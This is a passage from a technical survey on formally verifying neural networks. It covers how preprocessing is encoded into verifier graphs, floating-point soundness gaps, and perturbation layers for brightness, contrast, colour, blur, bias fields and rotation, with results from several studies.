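Alberti and colleagues tested how much the rewriting degrades the verifiers' performance by running ten ACAS Xu properties in normalized and in raw units on Marabou, maraboupy (Marabou's Python interface), PyRAT and nnenum. In the table below, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the other verifiers' answers.

| Verifier | Normalized units | Raw units |
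|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 7 correct, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 failures |
| maraboupy | 7 correct, 1 wrong, 2 timeouts | 4 wrong, 6 timeouts |
| PyRAT | 6 correct, 4 timeouts | 2 correct, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 10 correct | 7 correct, 3 crashes |

In total, the number of correct answers fell from 30 out of 40 to 9.

The reasons differ by tool. Marabou failed on every raw-unit query because it does not support *Concat*. PyRAT never contradicted its earlier answers but became slower. It took 38 seconds instead of 19 to prove φ2 and timed out after about four minutes on φ10, which had taken 13 seconds before. nnenum crashed on φ2, φ6 and φ7, which the researchers attribute to a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files. It solved the other seven in 9 seconds or less, so raw units are not inherently difficult for a verifier.

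maraboupy's results are more worrying. In raw units, it reported counterexamples to φ4, φ5 and φ9, although it had proved all three in normalized units. It also reported a counterexample to φ10 in both versions, while Marabou itself proved the normalized one. The tool had warned about floating-point problems on φ10, and CAISAR writes its constants in double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision. The researchers also found that Marabou and maraboupy behave inconsistently, and they reported this to the developers.

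All of these errors are false alarms, meaning counterexamples to properties that are true. None of the four tools made the more dangerous error here, a false proof, which declares a false property proved. Running the reported measurements through the original system exposes a false alarm, but a false proof comes with no measurements to run. False alarms are still a reason to distrust a tool's proofs on similar graphs, because a tool that misreads one of the added nodes analyzes the wrong function and can err in either direction.

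Some of these problems come from CAISAR's general method and can be avoided for ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu networks begin and end with dense layers, which can absorb the constants without any new operators. MathWorks' example does this in the opposite direction, turning networks that take raw measurements into networks that take normalized ones, because the recommended settings for α,β-CROWN were chosen for the normalized versions.

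### From the composed graph to the deployed system

Suppose a verifier does prove a property of the composed graph. The proof applies to the deployed system if three assumptions hold:

1. The preprocessing in the graph computes the same function as the preprocessing in the deployed system.
2. The verifier interprets every operator in the graph correctly and bounds it soundly.
3. A proof about real numbers also covers the floating-point calculation that the computer performs.

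Putting the preprocessing into the graph makes the property easier to read, but it does not establish any of these assumptions.

### Does the graph match the deployed preprocessing?

Preprocessing usually runs in application code outside the network file, so an engineer must reimplement it for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified model and the running program the implementation gap. They describe conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified, and cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy across a whole image-recognition pipeline. That figure includes camera noise, so it does not show how much preprocessing contributes.

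The simplest solution is to deploy the verified graph itself, so that the application passes raw data to the composed file and needs no second implementation of the preprocessing. As a safeguard, Vehicle stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each network file and rejects the old proof if the file changes. However, the software that runs an ONNX file may merge layers or choose a different convolution algorithm to save time. The code that decodes the image or reads the sensor also remains outside the graph.

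The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning applications. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's process requires developers to move the trained model onto the aircraft's hardware and software without adversely affecting its behaviour, and ends with an independent verification step. Rewriting the preprocessing for the aircraft's computer can change the system's behaviour even if the network's weights stay the same, so a proof about the original graph would not be enough to show that the transfer succeeded.

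If the deployed system needs its own preprocessing code, engineers can test whether it matches the graph. For affine preprocessing with n inputs, n + 1 tests are enough, apart from rounding, because the values at n + 1 suitable points determine an affine function. Suitable points include the all-zero input and, for each coordinate, an input in which only that coordinate is nonzero. Normalization for ACAS Xu therefore needs six tests. A 640 by 480 colour photograph would need 921,601, but if each output depends only on its neighbourhood, one test image can check many pixels that are far apart. These tests are sufficient only if the deployed code is affine. Clipping or rounding to 8 bits breaks that assumption, so testing on ordinary images is still worthwhile.

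Proving that two whole networks are equivalent is much harder. Alberti and colleagues used several verifiers to check whether two networks with five inputs always produce scores within 0.125 of each other, and every verifier timed out. Comparing only the preprocessing maps is easier, because the difference between two affine maps is also affine and its largest value over a box is easy to compute. If the two maps never differ by more than δ in any network input, the verifier can check the property on f(p(x) + d) for every d whose coordinates lie between −δ and δ. A proof of this slightly stronger property covers both implementations.

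### Does the verifier handle the added operators correctly?

Every operator in the graph is another place where the verifier can go wrong. ONNX has no formal semantics, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence. Other descriptions refer the reader to PyTorch or similar software for details. Verifier developers have to interpret these descriptions and often write separate code for each operator, which Cordeiro and colleagues call tedious and error-prone. Users find out if an operator is missing, as *Concat* is in Marabou, but a misinterpreted operator can produce a wrong answer without warning.

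Using fewer kinds of operators reduces this risk, which is another reason to express preprocessing as dense layers or convolutions where possible. Running several verifiers on the same query also helps, and CAISAR makes this easy. Such a comparison revealed the disagreement between Marabou and maraboupy, but it can't reveal a misreading that all the verifiers share.

A stronger safeguard is a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a smaller program can check. Marabou can produce these certificates, and researchers have written a checker for them in Imandra, a language for verified programs. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. A certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the equations the verifier built, but not necessarily that those equations describe the original network file, so a misread resize operator could still go unnoticed.

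Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that Vehicle's method of translating specifications into verifier queries is sound. The proof guards against conversion errors like the forgotten score threshold, as long as the user has written the correct constants.

### Do proofs about real numbers cover floating-point execution?

Because of rounding, a property that is true in real arithmetic can be false in the running program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases in real arithmetic. In single precision, it evaluates to 0.9375 at x = 15 but to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

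Converting to raw units does not have to make rounding error worse. The single-precision number nearest to 55,947.691 is 55,947.69140625. After normalization, the difference is about 7 billionths, which matters only if the score is extremely close to its threshold.

But an attacker can look for such cases, or create them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict the proofs of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks whose behaviour depends on how the computer adds numbers. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the computer rounds away the 1. In double precision, it gives 1. They added neurons that detect this difference and change the network's answers. One of their digit classifiers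 had an accuracy of 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another switched between the same two accuracies on a graphics processor when the batch size changed from 1 to 10, because this changed the order of the additions.

All ten configurations of the eight verifiers tested missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still compute something else.

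These networks were designed to be malicious. The results show that a proof in real arithmetic cannot rule out this behavior, but they do not show that ordinary networks behave this way. VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption visible. To have the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, a user must declare its inputs and outputs with the type "real", which signals that the result may be unsound for the deployed network.

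Szász and colleagues proved that interval propagation is sound for the deployed network if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. But ONNX files do not record the order of additions, and parallel hardware often changes it from run to run.

A verifier can also leave a margin for rounding error. Classical error analysis shows that the rounding error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most about (n − 1)·u·S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1000 numbers with S = 100, this bound is about 0.006. The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, which gives a bound of about 1026 for a true sum of 512. A verifier that used this bound would answer "unknown" instead of declaring the network safe. But the bounds accumulate over many layers, so the verifier may also fail to prove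 properties of harmless networks. Researchers are also working on certificates for floating-point execution, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

Software verifiers are more direct because they analyze the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* evaluates eight of them on 912 examples of neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

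Preprocessing code is often simple enough to check without such a tool. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values in each colour channel, so 768 runs cover standardization for three channels. Bilinear resizing combines four pixels, and a computer can test all 4.3 billion or so combinations of four 8-bit values for one fixed set of weights. These checks give the exact rounding error of the preprocessing step, and the verifier can widen the set of network inputs by this error, as the margin δ. The network's own rounding error needs a separate bound.

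Integer arithmetic would remove part of the problem, since the order of additions does not affect the result as long as no number exceeds the available range. Many deployed networks already use 8-bit integers to save time and memory. But most of the verifiers discussed here work with real numbers, and checking an integer network generally requires different methods, such as integer programming or SMT solvers that model individual bits.

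## Brightness, contrast, colour and blur as extra inputs

The preprocessing steps described so far have fixed constants, so each raw image produces exactly one network input. Nobody knows in advance how bright a scene will be, but a verifier can handle changes in lighting if the strength of the change becomes an input. The engineer fixes the photograph, adds a small layer before the network to apply the change, and lets the verifier vary only the transformation parameters.

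*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) calls this a semantic perturbation layer. If g(ε) is the changed image for parameter values ε, the verifier analyzes f(g(ε)) over a box of parameter values. Any tool that accepts a box of inputs can do this without modification. The box often has only one or two dimensions, even if the photograph has 150,528 values.

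### A layer for brightness and contrast

A simple model of lighting replaces each pixel value x with αx + β, where α scales the values and β shifts them all by the same amount. For a known image, this expression is linear in α and β, so a dense layer with two inputs can compute it. The pixel values become the weights for α, and every weight for β is 1. For an image with the three pixels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the layer computes 0.2α + β, 0.5α + β and 0.9α + β.

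The results can leave the range from 0 to 1, so the layer also clips them with the same pair of ReLUs as after resizing. On this scale, clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Let α range from 0.8 to 1.2 and β from −0.1 to 0.1:

| Original pixel | Range before clipping | Range after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.18 | 0.62 to 1 |

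Only the brightest pixel can reach a limit, so five of the six ReLUs stay on one side of zero. A complete verifier has to consider two cases for the sixth.

How the clipping is written can affect the bounds. For the brightest pixel, interval propagation bounds the two ReLUs separately and returns [0.44, 1.18]. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) uses a nested form equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)). This form computes the same function, but interval propagation returns its exact range, [0.62, 1].

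Researchers do not agree on what to call these changes. In Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, changing brightness means adding a constant, while *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) defines it as multiplying by a constant. A certificate for "10% brightness" is therefore unclear without the formula.

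### The parameter set and the pixel box

The smallest box around the changed images contains an image whose first pixel is 0.34 and whose second is 0.30, but no pair of parameters can produce it. The first pixel reaches 0.34 only when α = 1.2 and β = 0.1, and the second falls to 0.30 only when α = 0.8 and β = −0.1. The second pixel is always brighter than the first by 0.3α, which is at least 0.24.

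Before clipping, the possible images form a parallelogram inside the three-dimensional box. For a photograph with 150,528 values, they would still form a parallelogram, but the box would have 150,528 dimensions. As with resizing, a verifier that starts from the box may report an impossible image as a counterexample.

Adding the layer does not help every verifier. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that interval propagation gives the same output bounds for a brightness shift of up to λ as for a box in which every pixel varies independently by up to λ. Interval propagation loses the connection between the pixels, as it does with resizing, while methods that carry linear expressions in α and β through the network keep it.

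With few inputs, it is also practical to divide a transformation parameter's range into short intervals and verify each one separately, which is called parameter splitting. Ten intervals for α require ten runs, each with tighter bounds. Splitting a pixel box once along every dimension would give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ smaller boxes.

Mohapatra and colleagues point out that testing many parameter values cannot replace a proof, because a continuous range always has untested values between the tested ones. This is true in real arithmetic, but software that rounds the changed image to 8 bits can produce only finitely many images. As α rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and nothing else varies, the rounded value of a pixel with camera value v changes at most 0.4v + 1 times. Over all 256 possible values of v, this adds up to at most about 13,300 changes, however large the image, so a computer can run the network on every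 resulting image. If β also varies, the limit rises to a few hundred million images, and a verifier becomes more attractive.

### Adding pixel noise

A real image can be both darker and noisier than the original. Brightness shifts are easy to combine with pixel noise because the changed pixel is x + n + b, where x is the original pixel value, n is the noise in that pixel and b is the brightness shift shared by all pixels. This sum is linear in n and b. Elboher and colleagues encode it by adding one input for b to the network's ordinary pixel inputs. The same network file works for every image because the user sets the image through the limits on the pixel inputs.

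Elboher and colleagues define the pixel after a contrast change as μ + c(x − μ), where x is the original pixel, μ is a fixed mean brightness and c is the unknown contrast factor. If x also contains unknown noise n, the formula includes the product of c and n, which most verifiers cannot represent exactly. The researchers therefore build a separate network for each image, storing its pixel values as weights, and report no immediate way to add noise.

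A sound approximation is possible, however. If the noise comes before the contrast change, it contributes c·n to the pixel. With c at most 1.2 and n at most ε in size, this product lies between −1.2ε and 1.2ε. The engineer can replace it with an independent noise term in that range, added after the contrast change, which makes the formula linear again. This loses some precision, because at c = 0.8 the noise can only reach 0.8ε but the approximation still allows 1.2ε.

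### A runway classifier under brightness, contrast and noise

Elboher and colleagues applied these layers to a prototype from Airbus that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. Airbus had collected the video from 400 flights. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and takes 32×32-pixel grayscale images, which the researchers resampled from 224×224-pixel crops. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

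The researchers verified these 1,145 images with Marabou, allowing 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image. The analysis of 48 images timed out for the combinations of brightness and noise. The table counts those images as unproved in the brightness and noise rows, and gives certified accuracy as a share of all 1,342 test images.

| Change | Limit | Images proved robust | Certified accuracy |
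|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.1 | 1,073 | 80.0% |
| Brightness shift | 0.5 | 958 | 71.4% |
| Contrast factor | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 | 82.2% |
| Contrast factor | 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 | 62.5% |
| Contrast factor | 0.1 to 1.9 | 241 | 18.0% |
| Pixel noise | 0.05 | 235 | 17.5% |
| Pixel noise | 0.1 | 14 | 1.0% |

The researchers conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring because lighting is hard to predict, while engineers can partly reduce camera noise. But the noise property is stricter by construction, because it lets 1,024 pixels vary independently and includes every brightness shift of the same size. With noise of 0.05, Marabou found counterexamples for 325 images and left another 537 undecided.

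Having fewer unknowns also made the proofs faster. Successful proofs for brightness alone took between 70 and 84 seconds on average, compared with 315 seconds for noise of 0.05 and 1,887 seconds for noise of 0.1.

To reduce the number of queries, the researchers relied on the fact that a proof for a large change also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small change also holds for every larger one. For each image, their algorithm followed the boundary between proved and disproved combinations of brightness and noise instead of checking the whole grid. It inferred 59% of the answers and called Marabou for the other 13,231. A binary search over the contrast limits avoided 62% of the calls.

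Image size matters little for brightness and contrast changes if the resampling takes weighted averages whose weights sum to 1. Shifting every pixel of the original crop by 0.1 then shifts every pixel of the small image by 0.1, and contrast changes carry over in the same way. This no longer holds once pixels clip, and the layers in this study do not include clipping. With a shift of −0.5, a pixel of 0.2 becomes −0.3 in the verified model, while a camera would record 0. The proofs for large shifts therefore do not strictly cover the clipped image.

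### Hue, saturation and lightness

To change an image's colour, software usually converts the image to hue, saturation and lightness, changes one of these and converts back. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is how vivid the colour is, and lightness runs from black to white. For a fixed image, the first conversion uses only known pixel values, so an engineer can compute it in advance. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the layer only has to express the conversion back, and that ReLUs can do this.

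Take a pixel with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2. Its lightness is the average of its largest and smallest values, 0.5. Its hue is 0.333 on a scale from 0 to 6, where one unit is 60 degrees. If h is the shifted hue, the new red value is 0.6·φ(h) + 0.2, where 0.6 is the gap between the largest and smallest values, 0.2 is the smallest value, and

φ(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

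Green and blue have similar formulas. Shifting the hue by one unit gives h = 1.333 and φ(h) = 0.667, so red falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Green rises to 0.8 and blue stays at 0.2.

These formulas are exact for h between 0 and 6, but they do not account for hue repeating outside that range. If the hue of a pure red pixel moves from 0 to −0.1, the pixel should gain a little blue, but the formulas leave it pure red. A layer for pixels whose hue can leave the range needs additional ReLUs that continue the pattern below 0 and above 6.

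Saturation is simpler because each colour value changes linearly with it, and two ReLUs keep the saturation between 0 and 1. Raising the example pixel's saturation from 0.6 to 0.9 changes its colour to (0.95, 0.35, 0.05). The layer is exact for coloured pixels, but the formula divides by the original saturation, so gray pixels need a separate rule, such as leaving them gray.

Changing the lightness also changes how far apart the three colour values can be. They can differ most at a lightness of 0.5 and must all be equal for black and white. With l as the new lightness, limited to the range from 0 to 1, the required factor is

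1 − |2l − 1| = ReLU(2l) − 2·ReLU(2l − 1) + ReLU(2l − 2)

The paper's ReLU formula appears to have its signs reversed. At l = 0.7 it gives 0.4, while the paper's definition gives 0.6. With the correct signs, the layer is exact except for pixels that start out black or white, where the formula divides by zero. An exact layer for one colour property does not extend to several at once, because changing hue and saturation together multiplies one unknown by another.

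Mohapatra and colleagues compared their layers with pixel boxes on 200 test images for each network. The table gives the average size of the largest certified change for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the average change at which a grid search found an error, an upper limit on what any method could certify.

| Change | Pixel box | Layer | Layer with splitting | Error found at |
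|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Saturation | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

The box certified about 3 degrees of hue, the layer 24, and the layer with splitting 108. The gap to the last column is small, so little precision remains to be gained for this network. These values concern one randomly chosen wrong class per image, and ruling out every wrong class could give smaller values. Mohapatra and colleagues also encoded rotation as a layer, but its formula is much less linear and needed far more splitting.

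### Blur and camera shake

Blurring is a convolution that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If both the image and the kernel can vary, the convolution multiplies unknowns together. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) avoids this by fixing the image and letting the kernel depend linearly on a strength z.

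At z = 0, the kernel has a 1 in the centre and leaves the image unchanged. At z = 1, it applies the full blur. For diagonal camera shake over three pixels, the full kernel has three weights of 1/3 along the diagonal. Moving in a straight line between the two kernels gives a centre weight of 1 − 2z/3 and a weight of z/3 for each of the two diagonal neighbours. If the centre pixel is 0.9 and its neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6, the blurred pixel is

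0.9(1 − 2z/3) + 0.3z/3 + 0.6z/3 = 0.9 − 0.3z

The same happens at every pixel. If the kernel is Az + B, the blurred image is (I∗A)z + I∗B, where I is the image and ∗ is convolution. The engineer computes the two convolutions once with ordinary software and stores the results as the weights and biases of a layer whose only input is z. Blurring needs no clipping because an average always stays within the range of the original pixels. Sharpening uses negative weights, so it can produce values outside that range.

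Brückner and Lomuscio tested 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. The table gives the number of images they proved robust for every strength up to the limit. The verifier found counterexamples for all the others.

| Change | 3 by 3 kernel, z up to 1 | 9 by 9 kernel, z up to 0.2 | 9 by 9 kernel, z up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (equal weights) | 32 | 46 | 10 |
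| Camera shake, 0° | 42 | 45 | 19 |
| Camera shake, 45° | 40 | 46 | 17 |
| Camera shake, 90° | 42 | 46 | 17 |
| Camera shake, 135° | 35 | 45 | 21 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 40 |

An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried to cover all blur kernels of a given size at once. It lets each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood, so the result is again a pixel box. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented it and could not prove robustness for any image in their four benchmarks. Their own method needs a separate run for each kind of blur but gives more useful results.

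The parameter z only roughly measures how far the camera moved. Halfway to a nine-pixel shake, the centre pixel still has a weight of 0.56 and the other eight have 0.06 each. This produces a sharp image with a faint streak over it, whereas a real five-pixel shake would give five equal weights of 0.2. An engineer could instead use z to move from the five-pixel kernel to the seven-pixel one, since the same algebra works between any two kernels.

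Some cameras need a more detailed model. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on an industrial wildfire detector, the manufacturer supplied a blur function with four parameters, but its nonlinear operations were hard to encode for current verifiers. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the function and placed that network in front of the detector. They argue that the imitation error is negligible compared with the sensor noise, but the proof applies only to the imitation. Extending it to the manufacturer's function would require a proven bound on the imitation error, which the verifier could then add as pixel noise.

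### Uneven lighting as a bias field

The formula αx + β changes every part of the image in the same way, but a lamp brightens one side more than the other, and many lenses darken the corners. A bias field models these gradual differences by multiplying each pixel by a polynomial in its position. In one dimension, a linear field multiplies pixel i of n by a₀ + a₁·i/n. With a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 0.3, the factors for the three example pixels are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.22, 0.6, 1.17) before clipping.

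Since the pixels and their positions are known, the changed image is linear in the coefficients a₀ and a₁, and a dense layer can compute it exactly. A third-order field in two dimensions has 16 coefficients. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a competition benchmark of this kind with a strength of ε = 0.06. In Henriksen and Lomuscio's parameterization, the constant coefficient can then vary by 0.06 and each of the other 15 by 0.004, so the brightness factor can vary by about 6% in one corner of the image and 12% in the opposite one.

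*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), by Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, reports using the method to analyze networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MRI scans. Bias fields are common in MRI because the magnetic equipment is never perfectly uniform.

Whether the proofs succeed depends heavily on how the network was trained. In the experiments by Henriksen and Lomuscio, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 82.9%. Its certified accuracy was 65.7% for the weakest of five bias-field strengths, 5.7% at ten times that strength and 0% at forty times. The verifier was incomplete, so the 0% does not mean that every image had a counterexample. The researchers then trained networks to keep the computed bounds small:

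- With bounds from interval propagation, accuracy fell to 46.3%, and certified accuracy at the greatest strength was 35.2%.
- With bounds that track the shared coefficients, accuracy was 76.6% and certified accuracy 62.9%.

For a network that classifies brain tumours in MRI scans, the second kind of training gave 97.4% ordinary accuracy and 96.6% certified accuracy at the greatest strength.

### How well the layers match real lighting

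Real lighting, however, is neither uniform nor linear by the time the image reaches the network. Cameras apply a curve that brightens dark areas instead of storing the amount of light directly, and they often adjust the exposure and colours as well.

Even with the curve, αx + β can describe a brightness change exactly. Suppose a camera stores the square root of the light, as many cameras roughly do. The pixels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 then correspond to light levels of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81. If the light doubles everywhere, every stored value grows by a factor of √2, so α = √2 (about 1.41) and β = 0 match the change exactly until pixels clip.

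Stray light, for example from fog or a reflection in the lens, adds the same amount everywhere instead. If it adds 0.05 to each light level, the stored pixels become 0.300, 0.548 and 0.927. No values of α and β produce this image, because a line through the first and last pixels gives 0.569 for the middle one, about five camera steps too high. A verifier can still cover the image by adding independent noise of up to 0.011 to each pixel of αx + β. The query stays linear because the noise is added after the contrast change. But the runway study found that noise makes proofs much harder.

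The curve itself can also be adjustable. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* lists gamma correction, which replaces a pixel x with xʳ, alongside brightness and contrast. ReLUs cannot express this exactly, but for a fixed pixel the result depends only on r and is nearly linear over a short range. For x = 0.5 and r between 0.8 and 1.25, the line joining the endpoints is at most about 0.006 above the true value, so a linear relaxation would be tight.

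A bias field modelled as a third-order polynomial changes gradually, so it cannot represent the sharp edge of a shadow that crosses a traffic sign. Cameras that process different areas of an image differently can also produce changes that none of these layers describe.

The certified ranges can also be small compared with ordinary changes in daylight. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) reports that its verification can handle contrast changes of 1% and brightness changes of 2/255. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers a wider range, from 80% to 120% of the original brightness. Its verification runs took less than a second, but the researchers generated images by randomly sampling brightness levels, which is less direct than giving the verifier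 brightness as an input. One specification failed for one of the two controller architectures under both brightness changes and vertical motion blur.

The difference between day and night is much larger. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with real photographs of traffic signs, divided into those taken at night and those taken during the day. Ordinary classifiers reached a test accuracy of about 50%. Classifiers trained with a learned model of how signs change from night to day did 10 to 20% better. A learned model could also go in front of a classifier for verification, as in the wildfire study, but the proof would cover only the lighting changes that the model can generate.

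## Rotation, scaling and translation encoded one operation at a time

Unlike a brightness change, a rotation moves the image across the pixel grid, so the value at a given position comes from different parts of the original image as the angle changes. The angle is still a single number, but none of the layers described so far can compute the rotated image from it exactly.

The first methods for this problem bound each step of the calculation separately: the sine and cosine, the products, and the interpolation. This is simple to implement, but every step loses some precision.

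### Finding the source of each pixel

Image software usually computes a rotated image backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the position in the original that the rotation would move there, then interpolates between the original pixels around that position.

Let (u, v) be a pixel's position measured from the centre of the image, with u pointing right and v pointing up. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give the source position (u′, v′) for four transformations:

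| Transformation | u′ | v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by φ | u cos φ + v sin φ | v cos φ − u sin φ |
| Shift by (s, t) | u − s | v − t |
| Scaling by 1 + λ | u / (1 + λ) | v / (1 + λ) |
| Horizontal shear by γ | u − γv | v |

When an image is rotated by 5 degrees, the output pixel at (3, 4) takes its value from the source position (3.337, 3.723). Bilinear interpolation gives weights of 0.479 to the original pixel at (3, 4), 0.244 to (4, 4), 0.183 to (3, 3) and 0.093 to (4, 3). If the angle is known, these weights are constants, so the rotation is a fixed matrix, like a resize.

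If the angle can vary, the weights vary with it. The weight of the pixel at (4, 3) is

(3 cos φ + 4 sin φ − 3)(4 − 4 cos φ + 3 sin φ)

and multiplying this out produces squares and products of sines and cosines. The formula also stops applying at about 16.3 degrees, where the source position reaches (4, 3) and moves on to a different group of four pixels. As a function of the angle, the pixel value is therefore a chain of curved pieces.

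A purely horizontal shift is much easier to encode. Between two neighbouring whole-number shifts, every pixel value is linear in the shift s, so a dense layer with one input is exact. Shifts of up to two pixels left or right need only four such layers. Adding a vertical shift t introduces products of s and t, and the layer is no longer exact. Mohapatra and colleagues allow only whole-pixel shifts, which excludes the fractional shifts a moving camera produces. They test every shifted image, which took less than 1.5 seconds on average for each of their networks.

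When a source position lies outside the original image, the software has to use a padding value. Yang and colleagues use black by default, and their formula fades a border pixel to black as its source moves one pixel beyond the edge. The rotation algorithm in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) interpolates only if all the surrounding pixels lie inside the image, so a border pixel can turn black abruptly. Mohapatra and colleagues extend the border colours outwards.

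Mohapatra and colleagues also replace bilinear interpolation with an average weighted by straight-line distance. For the four pixels in the first section's interpolation example, this gives 96.5 instead of 102.5, a difference of six camera steps. As with resizing, a proof applies only to systems that use the same interpolation method.

### Bounds that forget the shared angle

With nearest-neighbour interpolation, each new pixel copies a single original pixel, so a 28 by 28 digit image has only a few thousand different rotated versions within 30 degrees. A computer can test them all. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that testing every version is infeasible with bilinear interpolation.

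*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented the first proofs for rotation with interpolation. Its method carries an interval of angles through every step of the rotation to get lower and upper limits for each pixel. The verifier DeepPoly then analyzes the network on the box defined by these limits. The method also allows noise in the original pixels. Both the pixel and its weight are then intervals, and the method multiplies them using the ordinary rule for intervals.

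The pixel at (3, 4) shows where precision is lost. Suppose the rotation angle ranges from 0 to 10 degrees and the image is a uniform gray of 0.5. If we ignore the border, rotation doesn't change the image, so the pixel's true value is always 0.5.

| Quantity | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| u′ | 3 to 3.65 | 2.95 to 3.69 |
| v′ | 3.42 to 4 | 3.42 to 4 |
| Weight of column 3 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 |
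| Weight of column 4 | 0 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Sum of all weights | 1 | 0.13 to 2.75 |
| Pixel value | 0.5 | 0.06 to 1.38 |

The first error appears in u′, where the interval rule combines the smallest cosine with the smallest sine, although these belong to different angles. This puts the lower limit for u′ below 3, so pixels in column 2 also seem to contribute. Most of the precision is lost later, when the interval rule allows the weights of columns 3 and 4 to be both large or both small, even though one must rise by the same amount as the other falls.

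Rewriting the interpolation as one pixel plus weighted differences would fix the loose bounds for this gray image, because all the differences are zero. At an edge in a real photograph, the differences are large and the bounds remain loose.

In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues extended the interval method to other transformations and tested it on networks trained to resist them. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the method certified 7.1% of the correctly classified images, although an attack that tried 100 random rotations per image found no errors. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, the method certified none, and the attack succeeded on 1%. Random attacks can miss errors, but the size of the gap suggests that it comes mostly from loose bounds.

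The researchers then replaced the intervals with linear bounds for each addition and multiplication, which partly preserve the connection to the transformation parameter. In a separate comparison, the linear bounds raised the certified share from 0% to 14% for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, and from 0% to 23% for scaling by up to 4%. Better bounds for single operations therefore help, but the errors still add up over the sequence.

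### Parameter splitting and its limits

Shorter angle intervals reduce the error. If the angle ranges only from 5 to 5.25 degrees, the interval bounds for the gray pixel are 0.484 and 0.517. The width of these bounds falls from 1.31 to 0.033, roughly in proportion to the length of the angle interval. Singh and colleagues therefore split the angle range into short pieces, which is called parameter splitting.

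Larger images need shorter pieces, because pixels far from the centre move further. A rotation of 0.25 degrees moves the source of a corner pixel by 0.08 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, but by 0.69 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

Mohapatra and colleagues had the same problem with their rotation layer, which treats the weight of each original pixel as a special activation function of the angle. The weight is zero for most angles but can rise to 1 within a narrow range, so two straight lines bound it poorly. They estimate that splitting alone would take about 40,000 pieces to give good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

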